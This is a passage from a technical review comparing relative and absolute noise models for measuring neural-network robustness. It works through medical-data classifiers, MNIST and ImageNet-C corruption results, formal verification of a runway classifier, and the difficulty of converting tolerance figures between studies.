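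She suggests that the gene's large variance among AML patients might explain this, but notes that the third gene has the largest variance among ALL patients and shows no matching pattern. A simpler possibility is that the network treats a high reading of the fifth gene as evidence of AML, so raising the reading moves an AML patient away from the boundary and lowering it moves the patient towards it. When almost all the failures come from one class, any input that consistently pushes the score in one direction as it increases will look insensitive to noise of one sign. The matching pattern for ALL patients would be hard to see in the networks trained on the full dataset, because those patients seldom failed.

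This affects the proposal to reserve expensive measurements for the sensitive inputs. Most instruments err in both directions, so a gene that tolerates only upward errors still needs an accurate measurement.

### UnbiasedNets and QuanDA

UnbiasedNets is a method from the same group for reducing bias between classes. It adds artificial training samples and removes near-duplicates. Its definition of robustness uses an L-infinity limit, but its experiments disturbed the inputs by 1 to 40 per cent of their values, so they measured bias under relative noise. For each class, the method divides the number of misclassified inputs by the number of correctly classified ones, and with two classes the bias score is the difference between these ratios. On the leukaemia data, the score fell from 0.22 to an average of 0.12 over ten runs. On a three-class dataset of iris flowers, the score did not improve,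 going from 0.47 to 0.49.

QuanDA estimates how likely a network is to satisfy a safety rule when its inputs lie within given ranges. Naseer tested it on the aircraft controller ACAS Xu. One rule applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. Every value in a range is equally likely, and there is no central sample to add noise to. The ranges are therefore neither relative nor absolute noise, and the results are probabilities that cannot be compared with a noise tolerance. She set the estimates to be within 0.05 of the true value with 87 per cent confidence, but this guarantee applies to individual layers, not to the network's final output.

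### Relative and norm-based noise on the same network

In their 2024 chapter, Naseer and colleagues tested a leukaemia network with the same design and accuracy, using relative and absolute noise. They replaced the original model checker with Storm, which can calculate the probability that a noisy sample gets the correct label. They used the earlier FANNet results to pick the most vulnerable test samples of each class. Relative noise went up to ±20 per cent of the raw reading, and absolute noise, limited by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, went up to 0.1 on the normalised inputs.

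| | Relative noise | Norm-based noise |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1% | 0.01 |
| Measured tolerance | 11% | Below 0.01 |
| Difference between classes | Only AML became less reliable | None visible |
| Difference between genes | Visible | None visible |

The relative tolerance agrees with the earlier result, which is reassuring because the two came from different model checkers. The chapter concludes that norm-based noise is inadequate for studying anything beyond robustness. Naseer repeats the experiment in her dissertation and lists it among her contributions as concrete evidence of the limits of norm-based noise.

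The tolerances of 11 per cent and less than 0.01 look far apart, but the first is a fraction of the patient's own reading and the second, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as the chapter describes, is a fraction of the gene's whole range. For a gene that ranges from 0 to 10,000, the largest permitted errors are:

| Reading | Relative noise, 1% | Relative noise, 11% | Normalised noise, 0.01 |
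|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| 500 | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| 909 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 550 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |

At a reading of 100, the smallest norm-based step is 100 times the smallest relative step and about nine times the relative noise that the network tolerated. At a reading of 5,000, the same norm-based step is less than a fifth of the tolerated relative noise. The chapter does not choose noise levels that disturb the samples by similar amounts in the two tests, and no single pair of levels could do so for every reading. The experiment therefore shows that the network passed one test and failed another, but not which kind of noise it handles better.

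The two results even reveal something about the patients. Suppose that every gene reading in a sample were more than one eleventh of that gene's range. Noise of 11 per cent would then move each reading by more than 0.01 of the range, so the relative test would contain every noisy sample that the norm-based test allows at 0.01. A network that passed the relative test could not fail the norm-based one. This network did fail it, so unless the failure lies between two whole percentages, at least one gene reading in the failing sample must have been below one eleventh of its range. (If the authors standardised the inputs, as the algorithm in the dissertation does, the reading must have been below one eleventh of a standard deviation.)

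The contrast is therefore likely due to low readings, which relative noise barely changes. A percentage probably also understates the array's error at these readings.

### Why the bias disappeared

The bias did not appear in the test with norm-based noise because all ten noise levels were above the tolerance. The relative levels ranged from well below the tolerance to well above it, so only the relative test could show where each class began to fail. Naseer and colleagues instead attribute the missing bias to the network's low robustness to norm-based noise.

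Large random noise can hide a difference in tolerance between two samples. For example, one sample might lie 1 unit from the decision boundary and another 4 units, with noise added to one input. If the noise is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5, the nearer sample keeps its label 60 per cent of the time and the farther one 90 per cent. If the noise runs from −100 to +100, the figures are 50.5 and 52 per cent, because the noise is so large that each sample is almost as likely to lose its label as to keep it.

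Something similar may have happened here. If the chosen patients were much closer to the boundary than 0.01, even the smallest norm-based step was too large to separate them. This would also explain why the L2 and L-infinity results overlapped, even though an L-infinity limit allows many more combinations at the same level.

The heart-disease results support this explanation. The heart network's relative tolerance was below the smallest step, as the norm-based tolerance was for leukaemia, but Naseer still found a moderate bias by counting the counterexamples from each class. A bias can therefore be found even when the tolerance is too small to measure, and nobody took the heart result as a sign that relative noise was unsuitable.

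In the dissertation's plots for single genes, the probability axis runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, although the network as a whole was almost always correct at the lower levels of relative noise. Naseer does not explain the difference. The order of the genes may still be informative, but it is hard to say how much more sensitive one is than another. The order may also partly reflect the size of the readings rather than the network.

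Testing relative noise in whole percentages, with no knowledge of the sensors, was enough to find the range in which the leukaemia network went from reliable to unreliable. The first choice of norm-based levels missed that range. Relative noise was therefore more convenient on this dataset, but on the heart data whole percentages were too coarse to locate the tolerance. The same group carried out both halves of the comparison on one small network, and no independent team seems to have repeated it.

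## Relative and absolute noise on images

Images are a harder test of both noise models than the medical data, because many pixels are exactly zero. One argument for relative noise is also weaker for images, since all pixels already share the same unit and range.

### A digit and its negative

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with bright ink on a black background. Researchers usually rescale the pixels so that black is 0 and white is 1. *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (Graham, 2013) reports that a digit has 150 non-zero pixels on average. The other 634 of its 784 pixels, or 81 per cent, are zero, so relative noise of any size leaves them black. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives almost the same average, 81.3 per cent, for images reduced to pure black and white,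 with values from 75 to 90 per cent.

A scanner would store the same digit as dark ink on white paper, which turns each value x into 1 − x. Relative noise of 10 per cent then has these limits:

| Part of the image | Value, bright ink | Limit | Value, dark ink | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Edge of a stroke | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Middle of a stroke | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

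Inverting the image moves relative noise from the ink to the background. If all 150 ink pixels have full brightness, relative noise can change 150 pixels before inversion and 634 after it. Absolute noise of 0.1 has the same limit at every pixel in both versions.

A network trained on bright ink may misread dark ink, so a fair comparison requires adapting the network too. This only requires reversing the sign of every weight in the first layer and adding the sum of each neuron's old weights to its constant. The adapted network then gives every inverted image the same scores as the original network gives the original image. Its absolute tolerance is also the same, but its relative tolerance can be completely different.

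For example, suppose a network tells 1s from 7s using a single pixel, which lies on the top bar of a 7 and in the background of a 1. It answers "7" if that pixel has more than half the full amount of ink.

| Digit | Storage | Pixel value | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Bright ink | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Bright ink | 0 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| 7 | Dark ink | 0 | 0.5 | Infinite |
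| 1 | Dark ink | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Relative noise of 60 per cent makes the network misread only 7s in one file format and only 1s in the other. A tester looking for bias between classes would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the format.

### Clipping at black and white

A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so most image studies clip noisy values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping shrinks both kinds of noise, but in different places:

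| Pixel value | Absolute noise, 0.1 | Relative noise, 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 only |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.045 to 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.855 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Clipping halves the range of absolute noise at both black and white, but it halves the range of relative noise only at white. It does not affect relative noise of 10 per cent at pixel values below 0.909. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to black or white, so clipping removes about half the range of absolute noise at nearly every pixel. Clipping only removes perturbations from the set, so the measured tolerance is at least as high with clipping as without it.

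With random noise, clipping also changes the average brightness. Gaussian noise on a black pixel is negative in half of all draws, and clipping resets those to black. The other draws raise the average by about 0.4σ, and the standard deviation falls from σ to about 0.58σ. White pixels darken by the same amount on average. At σ = 0.38, black pixels average 0.15 and white ones 0.85, so the image becomes grainy and loses almost a third of its contrast.

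At high noise levels, clipping removes most of any further increase in noise. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) tests models that combine images and text, using additive Gaussian noise with σ from 0.1 to 3 on the scale where white is 1. A mid-grey pixel becomes pure black or pure white in about 80 per cent of draws at σ = 2 and about 87 per cent at σ = 3, so the images differ much less than the nominal 50 per cent increase in noise suggests.

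### Attacks that change only the ink

An attack with a limit on the L2 norm can change any pixel, and on an MNIST digit it tends to smear grey over the black background. Beerens and Higham compared such attacks with ones that leave the background alone. Each search starts with a correctly labelled digit, aims for a particular wrong label, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the slope of every score with respect to every pixel.
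2. Treat the scores as straight lines with these slopes, and find the smallest change that would give the target label the highest score while keeping every pixel between black and white.
3. Make a tenth of that change and recompute the slopes. Repeat this about 30 times.
4. Take the total change as a direction, and find the smallest multiple of it that produces the target label after clipping. The attack fails if the change would have to be larger than the image itself, measured in the L2 norm.

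Each search defines the "smallest" change differently. A whole-image search minimises the L2 size of the change, a percentage search minimises the largest relative change to any pixel, and an ink search minimises the L2 size of a change confined to non-zero pixels.

The ink search uses absolute noise confined to the ink, although Beerens and Higham present it as another relative attack. It minimises the L2 size of the change and does not limit changes in proportion to brightness, so a pixel's value does not matter unless it is zero. Raising a pixel from 0.01 to 0.5 counts the same as lowering one from 0.5 to 0.01. Most of the sizes Beerens and Higham publish are the L2 size of the change divided by the L2 size of the whole image, not percentages of each pixel.

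In 900 attacks on 100 digits, the whole-image search needed the smallest changes in L2 size, the ink search needed larger ones, and the percentage search needed the largest. This order is unsurprising because the whole-image search can make every change the ink search can, along with many others, and the percentage search is not designed to keep the L2 size small.

The main network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, used the smooth function tanh instead of the ReLU, and labelled 97 per cent of test digits correctly. A version with ReLUs was equally accurate and about as easy to attack. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, reached 99 per cent and was harder to attack with the whole-image search. With the ink search, it was harder to attack only on the digits that needed the largest changes. Much of its extra robustness therefore seems to have been to background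 noise, which a test using only the L2 norm would not have revealed.

The wrong labels also changed. For 1,000 digits, Beerens and Higham recorded which wrong label needed the smallest change:

| Original and new label | Whole-image search | Ink search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 to 4 | 23% | 63% |
| 3 to 7 | 4% | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 42% | 18% |

Ink at full brightness can only fade, so the ink search tends to find labels that it can reach by removing ink. Fading the top of the loop in a 9 gives one common form of 4, but turning that 4 into a 9 requires new ink in the background. If the images were stored with dark ink, a search confined to non-zero pixels could darken the paper but not fade fully black ink, and the pattern would probably reverse.

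An attacker does not need access to the network's weights. Beerens and Higham also estimated the slopes by changing one pixel at a time by 0.001 and observing the scores, and the attacks worked essentially as well. The slopes alone are a poor guide to which digits are vulnerable. A sensitivity score calculated from them had a correlation of −0.52 with the size of the whole-image attack, but only −0.33 and −0.34 with the sizes of the percentage and ink attacks. Beerens and Higham suggest that the last two correlations are weaker because those attacks need larger changes, for which a straight-line approximation is less accurate.

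For a printed form or a cheque, the ink attack is more worrying than one that smears the background, because software can reset faint background pixels to black but cannot easily distinguish a deliberate change in the ink from blotches left by a pen. The attacks give only upper limits on tolerance, and these limits all come from one dataset and small networks.

### Speckle against Gaussian noise

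ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), adds artificial corruptions to photographs at five levels of severity. Its 15 standard corruptions include Gaussian noise but not speckle noise, which is multiplicative. Speckle is one of four extra corruptions that developers can use to tune their networks without fitting them to the test.

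The two noises differ in size at the same severity level. yamle, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, uses these standard deviations for images larger than 64 pixels across. The last column, calculated from them, gives the brightness at which both noises are equally strong before clipping.

| Severity | Gaussian, any pixel | Speckle, white pixel | Equal at brightness |
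|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Speckle is the stronger noise only for pixels brighter than this, so a network's accuracy under the two noises depends partly on how bright the photographs are. At severity 5, speckle also turns a pixel completely black in about 5 per cent of draws, whatever its brightness, because the random factor falls below zero.

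Both kinds of noise work well for training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on noisy photographs. Training with either Gaussian or speckle noise, at a carefully chosen level, beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C.

*HOLE* (2025) reports both relative and absolute noise for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

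| Network | No noise | Gaussian | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| Vision transformer | 96.0% | 91.5% | 94.5% |

The transformer is far more accurate under both noises, so the choice of noise does not affect the ranking of the networks. Speckle seems to harm ResNet-50 more than Gaussian noise does, while the reverse holds for the transformer. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the study gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for its Gaussian noise but no value for speckle. All its accuracies are also multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test on only 200 images. If so, the 4-point gap between the two noises for ResNet-50 is a difference of eight images.

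Most current studies either omit speckle or treat it as an extra. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests ways of speeding up a vision transformer by reducing the number of patches it processes. At severity 5, the network correctly labelled 41.7 per cent of images with speckle when the reduction was spread evenly across the layers, and 44.0 per cent when most of it came in the later layers. The study included speckle and the other three extra corruptions only to check that the 15 standard ones were not a favourable selection. *SwordBench* (2026) tried all 19 corruptions and kept Gaussian noise and shot noise, which imitates photon counting, because only those two consistently lowered accuracy across its networks.

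### Brightness and contrast

Gaussian and speckle noise both disturb each pixel separately, but a passing cloud or a different exposure changes the whole image at once. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, compared the two situations on a prototype network from Airbus. It labels grey images of 32 by 32 pixels as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these, and it was correct on 1,145 of 1,342 test images. They defined three changes to a pixel of value x:

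- Noise of level ε: x + n, where each pixel has its own n between −ε and ε.
- Brightness of level β: x + b, where all pixels share one b between −β and β.
- Contrast of level γ: μ + c(x − μ), where all pixels share one c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and μ is fixed at 0.2585.

Noise has an independent value for each of the 1,024 pixels, while brightness and contrast each apply one value to the whole image. Brightness is the coherent form of absolute noise. Contrast is the coherent form of relative noise, except that it measures each pixel's value from μ instead of from black, so it changes black pixels but not pixels at μ (0.2585). If μ were zero, contrast would be the shared gain error described earlier.

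Measuring from a mean also removes the problem with inversion. When x becomes 1 − x and μ becomes 1 − μ, the contrast change alters ink by the same amount in both formats, and the same is true of paper. The ImageNet-C code in yamle adjusts μ automatically, because it computes the mean from each photograph.

Elboher and colleagues checked all three changes with a formal verifier. For brightness and contrast, they added a layer in front of the network that computes the changed image from the single number b or c, so that an ordinary verifier could handle it. These are some of their results:

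| Change | Level | Proved robust | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The figures for noise and brightness cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and those for contrast cover all 1,145. The undecided counts for noise are what remains after subtracting the proofs and failures.

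Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. At equal levels it cannot be less sensitive to noise, because every brightness change of up to 0.1 is also a permitted noise of up to 0.1, with the same n at every pixel. The finding is therefore the size of the gap. Even if all the undecided images were robust, at most 24 per cent would tolerate noise of 0.1, compared with 98 per cent for brightness. For noise of 0.05, the possible range for the share of robust images is much wider, from 21 to 70 per cent.

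They also describe the network as similarly robust to brightness and contrast, but equal levels of the two do not change pixels equally. Contrast of 0.5 moves a white pixel by 0.37 and a black one by 0.13, whereas brightness of 0.5 can move both by 0.5. Yet contrast of 0.5 caused failures in 27 per cent of images, and brightness of 0.5 in only 13 per cent. The network therefore seems more sensitive to contrast for the same change in pixels. This is plausible, since changing brightness preserves the differences between pixels and reducing contrast shrinks them.

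Robustness was proved for 235 images under noise of 0.05 alone, and for 194 when brightness could also change by up to 0.1. The definitions do not clip the resulting pixel values, so some tested images contain values that no camera could record. The true tolerances may therefore be somewhat higher.

A high tolerance of noise does not guarantee a high tolerance of larger coherent changes. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested an ordinary digit classifier and three trained on worst-case noise. All four labelled about 98 per cent of digits correctly under shot noise. When the digits were made brighter, the ordinary network still labelled 97.3 per cent correctly, but the others fell to 44.6, 31.0 and 10.4 per cent, the last being about as accurate as guessing.

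Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work showing that one such network had learned to compare each pixel with a threshold of about 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so neither absolute noise below 0.5 nor relative noise below 50 per cent can push them across the threshold. However, a brightness increase of more than 0.5 makes the entire background look like ink. Testing with either kind of noise below those noise levels would not reveal this weakness.

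### Why absolute limits remain the convention

Absolute limits are common partly because early attack methods used them, but there are better reasons to use them for photographs. All pixels have the same scale, so a single limit treats them alike. Cameras produce some noise in dark areas, where relative noise allows almost none. Relative noise also makes a network's measured robustness depend on whether black is stored as 0 or 1, which is only a convention and should not affect the result.

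Absolute noise is an imperfect model of camera noise, because photon noise grows with brightness, though less than proportionally. Even with a fixed σ, results depend on more than the network's weights. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traced the weakness under Gaussian noise of CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, to the constants that normalise its inputs.

Relative noise has clearer uses in radar and ultrasound images, where speckle is a physical effect, and in documents with bright ink on a black background. For a document scanned as dark ink on white paper, a tester who wants to disturb only the ink can set each pixel's limit in proportion to 1 − x, using the weighted form from earlier. Photographs rarely have a uniform background. Beerens and Higham suggest using object recognition to identify the background pixels, which would make the perturbation set depend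 on a second network.

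## Comparing tolerance figures from different studies

"Five per cent noise" can mean 5 per cent of an input's value, of its standard deviation, of its range, or of the size of the whole sample. Two studies that report the same percentage may have tested very different amounts of noise. A reader can often convert the units, but the figures are still hard to compare if one study used worst-case noise and the other random noise, or if one reports the tolerance of its weakest sample and the other an average.

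### Five meanings of 5 per cent

In the heart-disease data from earlier, blood pressure has a standard deviation (SD) of 17.5 and ranges from 94 to 200. Suppose a patient aged 54 has a blood pressure of 130, a cholesterol of 246 and an ST depression of 1.

| Meaning of "5 per cent noise" | Calculation | Change in blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the value | 0.05 × 130 | 6.5 |
| 5% of the feature's SD | 0.05 × 17.5 | 0.9 |
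| 5% of the feature's range | 0.05 × (200 − 94) | 5.3 |
| 5% of the whole sample's L2 norm | 0.05 × √(54² + 130² + 246² + 1²) | Up to 14.2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of 26 decibels | Same as 5% of the norm | Up to 14.2 |

The limit on the norm applies to the whole sample, so blood pressure can change by 14.2 units only if the other three inputs stay the same. The limit also depends on the units of those inputs. If the laboratory reports cholesterol in millimoles per litre, 246 becomes about 6.4 and the limit falls from 14.2 to 7.0, although the patient has not changed.

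Engineers usually give the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(average squared signal / average squared noise)

If the noise has 5 per cent of the signal's norm, the signal's average square is 1/0.05² = 400 times that of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 × log₁₀(400), or about 26 decibels. Noise of 10 per cent gives 20 decibels, and noise of 1 per cent gives 40.

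Decibel figures can also be ambiguous. Some writers apply the percentage to the signal's power, which is its average square. Noise with 5 per cent of the power gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 13 decibels, and its norm is 22 per cent of the signal's. Others subtract the signal's mean before measuring its size. Random noise of 0.9 units on the blood pressure readings gives 26 decibels if "signal" means the variation between patients, but about 44 if it means the readings themselves. The audio study mentioned earlier measured noise relative to the peak of the recording. A limit of −40 decibels relative to the peak leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 37 decibels for a steady pure tone, but the ratio can be far lower for a recording that is mostly silent.

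### Noise as a share of the whole sample

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides the L2 size of the smallest harmful change by the L2 norm of the image and averages this ratio over the test images. Like the searches of Beerens and Higham, its attack treats the scores as linear and recomputes the slopes after each move, but it moves all the way to the nearest tie each time and stops when the label changes. For a linear score f with weights wᵢ, the distance to the nearest tie is |f| / √(Σwᵢ²).

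For the toy blood pressure classifier and the patient with readings of 120 and 80, the distance is 10/√2 = 7.07 and the norm of the sample is 144.2, so the ratio is 4.9 per cent. The same patient's relative tolerance is 5 per cent. The ratio can never exceed the relative tolerance, because noise of at most 5 per cent on every value has a norm of at most 5 per cent of the sample's norm. A network that withstands all noise up to a given percentage of the sample's norm therefore also withstands relative noise of that percentage. The converse is false, because noise limited only by its norm can fall entirely on one small input.

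Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their attack with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount. The figures are average sizes of the harmful changes, as a share of the image's norm:

| Network | Images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 20% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 11% | 39% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.0% | 13% |
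| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.3% | 12% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.19% | 4.7% |

CaffeNet looks more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool but less robust under the fast gradient sign method. The unit, images and networks are the same, so the change of search method reverses the ranking. Both methods give only upper limits on the true tolerance, and DeepFool's are much tighter. Part of the gap between the two methods' figures also arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarised the fast-gradient results with a single noise level for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 per cent of them.

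The ratio also depends on how the file stores the image. An MNIST digit with 150 fully bright pixels on black has a norm of √150 = 12.2. After inversion, the 634 white background pixels give a norm of √634 = 25.2. If an adapted network needs the same change in both formats, the ratio falls from 20 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

Later studies differ in whether they divide by the norm of the image. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) plots the mean L2 size of the changes, while Beerens and Higham still divide by the norm. A reader cannot convert one average into the other without the individual images. If changes of size 1 fool a network on two images with norms of 5 and 20, the mean ratio is 12.5 per cent, but dividing the mean change by the mean norm gives 8 per cent.

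### Noise as a share of the standard deviation

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) scale their noise to each feature. They add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation (SD) is σ times the feature's own, so σ = 0.05 is "5 per cent" of that feature's SD. They leave categorical features such as sex unchanged and round the noisy values of whole-number features. In some tests they add noise to every numeric value, and in others to each numeric value with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

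They add noise to the test set many times and compute the average squared error each time, rather than counting changed labels. They then find the level that the error stays below with 95 per cent probability. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). They divide the 95 per cent level by the error without noise, plot the result for σ from 0 to 1, and fit an S-shaped curve.

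The table gives their results with noise on every numeric value. The "knee" is where the fitted curve bends most sharply upwards, and the index is their overall measure of robustness, with 1 as the best score.

| Dataset | Error doubles at σ = | Knee at σ = | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination in 31 countries | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
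| Heart disease | Above 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The index ranks the cancer-death network first, yet that network's error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. At the knee of its curve, the error is 17.6 times the noise-free error. The heart-disease network ranks fourth, but its error has not quite doubled at σ = 1. This contradiction arises because Levene and Harris stretch every curve to the same height before computing the index, so it measures how early each curve rises but not how far.

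The doubling point has a weakness too, because it favours networks that were poor to begin with. Without noise, the heart network has a Brier score of 0.106 and the breast cancer network 0.020. At σ = 1, the heart network's error roughly doubles to about 0.21, while the breast cancer network's error, according to the fitted curve, grows fivefold but reaches only about 0.11. Levene and Harris recommend the knee for classifiers, but for breast cancer it falls at zero noise and so gives no usable tolerance. The two regression results deserve little weight, since each network had only 31 data points and was tested on its training data.

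### The hidden unit in absolute limits

Absolute limits have a similar problem because their values depend on how the input is scaled. Studies of images often allow each pixel to change by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which is 8/255, or 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network then divides a colour channel by its standard deviation of 0.247, the same limit becomes 0.127. Someone who applies 0.031 after the division allows a change of only about 2 brightness steps, a quarter of the intended 8.

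Colour channels can also have different standard deviations. If a second channel has a standard deviation of 0.2, the pixel limit of 8/255 becomes 0.157 in that channel after normalisation. When the standard deviations differ, no single limit on the normalised values is equivalent to a single limit on the pixels.

The rules of the annual verification competition give no unit for the robustness threshold ε. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues a year later both describe a typical task as a digit classifier, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network file on the submitted numbers, so ε applies to the numbers that the file takes as input. These are raw pixels if normalisation is the file's first layer, and normalised pixels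 if it happens outside the file. Anyone quoting a threshold from the competition needs to check where each benchmark normalises its inputs.

A competition score measures how many robustness questions a tool answered, so it cannot be used as a tolerance figure either. A tool earns as many points for finding a failure as for proving robustness, and the proposers of a benchmark can choose a different ε for each image.

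### Two networks for heart disease

Using FANNet+, Naseer found a tolerance below 1 per cent for her heart-disease network, whereas the error of Levene and Harris's network less than doubled when the noise was 100 per cent of each feature's standard deviation. These figures do not show that the second network is a hundred times more robust.

| | Naseer | Levene and Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Per cent of the patient's value | Share of the feature's SD |
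| Noise | Worst-case | Gaussian |
| Summary | Weakest correctly classified patient | Average error over all test patients |
| Inputs disturbed | Four continuous features | Numeric features, six of them continuous |
| Hidden layers | Three | Two |
| Weights and constants | 622 | 618 |
| Test accuracy | 86% | 85% |

The networks are similar in size and accuracy (618 is calculated from the published layer sizes), but they were not tested on the same patients. Levene and Harris report a total of 237 patients and say that they tested on a quarter of them, which would be about 59. But their accuracy of 85.33 per cent fits 64 correct answers out of 75, and 75 is a quarter of 300.

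One standard deviation (SD) of blood pressure is about 13 per cent of the average reading, so the noise levels for blood pressure are much closer than "1 per cent" and "100 per cent" make them appear. No single factor converts all the features, because one SD is about 21 per cent of the average for cholesterol and more than the average for ST depression.

Much of the remaining difference between the figures probably comes from how each study summarizes its results. Naseer's figure depends only on the most fragile patient. If a given level of noise changes the label of one patient in 36, the network's tolerance is below that level, but the average error barely changes. Random noise is also usually less harmful than worst-case noise. A single network could plausibly produce both results, so the two studies neither contradict nor confirm each other.

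### When conversion is possible

If a study publishes its raw samples and normalisation constants, a reader can convert its noise limits exactly. A limit of 5 per cent of the blood pressure range is 5.3 units, or 0.30 standard deviations, for every patient. This is 4.1 per cent of a reading of 130, but the percentage is different for other readings.

Converting the tolerance itself is harder, because the two noise models usually give perturbation sets of different shapes. The conversion is exact when the shapes match, which happens if the study disturbs only one input or if switching models changes the limits for all inputs by the same factor. For example, with one noisy reading of 130, an absolute tolerance of 6.5 units is a relative tolerance of 5 per cent for any network.

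When the shapes differ, the inequality between absolute and relative tolerance extends to any two sets of weights. Suppose that a study limits the noise on input i to t × wᵢ and finds a tolerance of t. Under limits of the form s × vᵢ, the tolerance s of the same sample must satisfy

t × (smallest wᵢ/vᵢ) ≤ s ≤ t × (largest wᵢ/vᵢ)

The proof again fits each box inside the other. In the conversion from SDs to percentages, wᵢ is the feature's SD and vᵢ is the size of the patient's value. For a patient with average values in the heart data, wᵢ/vᵢ ranges from 0.133 for blood pressure to 1.12 for ST depression, so a tolerance of 0.25 SDs means a relative tolerance between 3.3 and 28 per cent. The imaginary linear network from earlier had a tolerance of 0.25 SDs and a relative tolerance of 5.2 per cent, near the lower end of this range.

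A tolerance measured in one norm puts bounds on the tolerance in another. For a network with d inputs, the L2 tolerance is at least the L-infinity tolerance and at most √d times as large. √d is 2 for four medical features, 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Bounds that wide are seldom useful for comparing two networks.

A summary may also leave out the information needed to work out the network tolerance. If 90 per cent of samples are robust at 5 units, the network tolerance is below 5, but it could be 4.9 or 0.1. The mean tolerance gives an upper limit on the minimum but no useful lower limit. Two studies can also use different names for the same summary, which makes it hard to see that their figures measure the same thing. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues list "astuteness", "adversarial accuracy" and "certified accuracy" in *Robustness Margin*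 as other names for the share of samples that stay robust at a given noise level.

In some cases a reader can recover neither an exact figure nor bounds:

- The study does not say whether its limit applies to raw or normalised inputs, or omits the constants.
- It reports only average accuracy under Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, and the reader wants a worst-case tolerance.
- The two studies used different networks and different samples. Even perfect unit conversion cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

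### Matching the amount of noise

A study that wants to know whether absolute or relative noise is more harmful has to apply comparable amounts of each. One way is to make the average squared noise equal. If absolute noise has standard deviation σ on every input, and relative noise has standard deviation s × |xᵢ| on input i, the averages match when

σ = s × √(average of xᵢ²)

For the sample (100, 2), relative noise of 5 per cent gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as absolute noise of 0.05 × √(10,004/2) = 3.54 units. The formula also converts a percentage limit into a fixed limit when the noise is uniform within its limits, because the average square of uniform noise is one third of the squared limit in both cases.

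Levene and Harris's published results are a partial check on how well such matching works, though they did not use them this way. When they disturbed each value with probability q, the average squared noise was q × σ² in units of the squared SD, so the equivalent noise on every value is σ × √q. The table applies this correction to the noise levels at which the error doubled.

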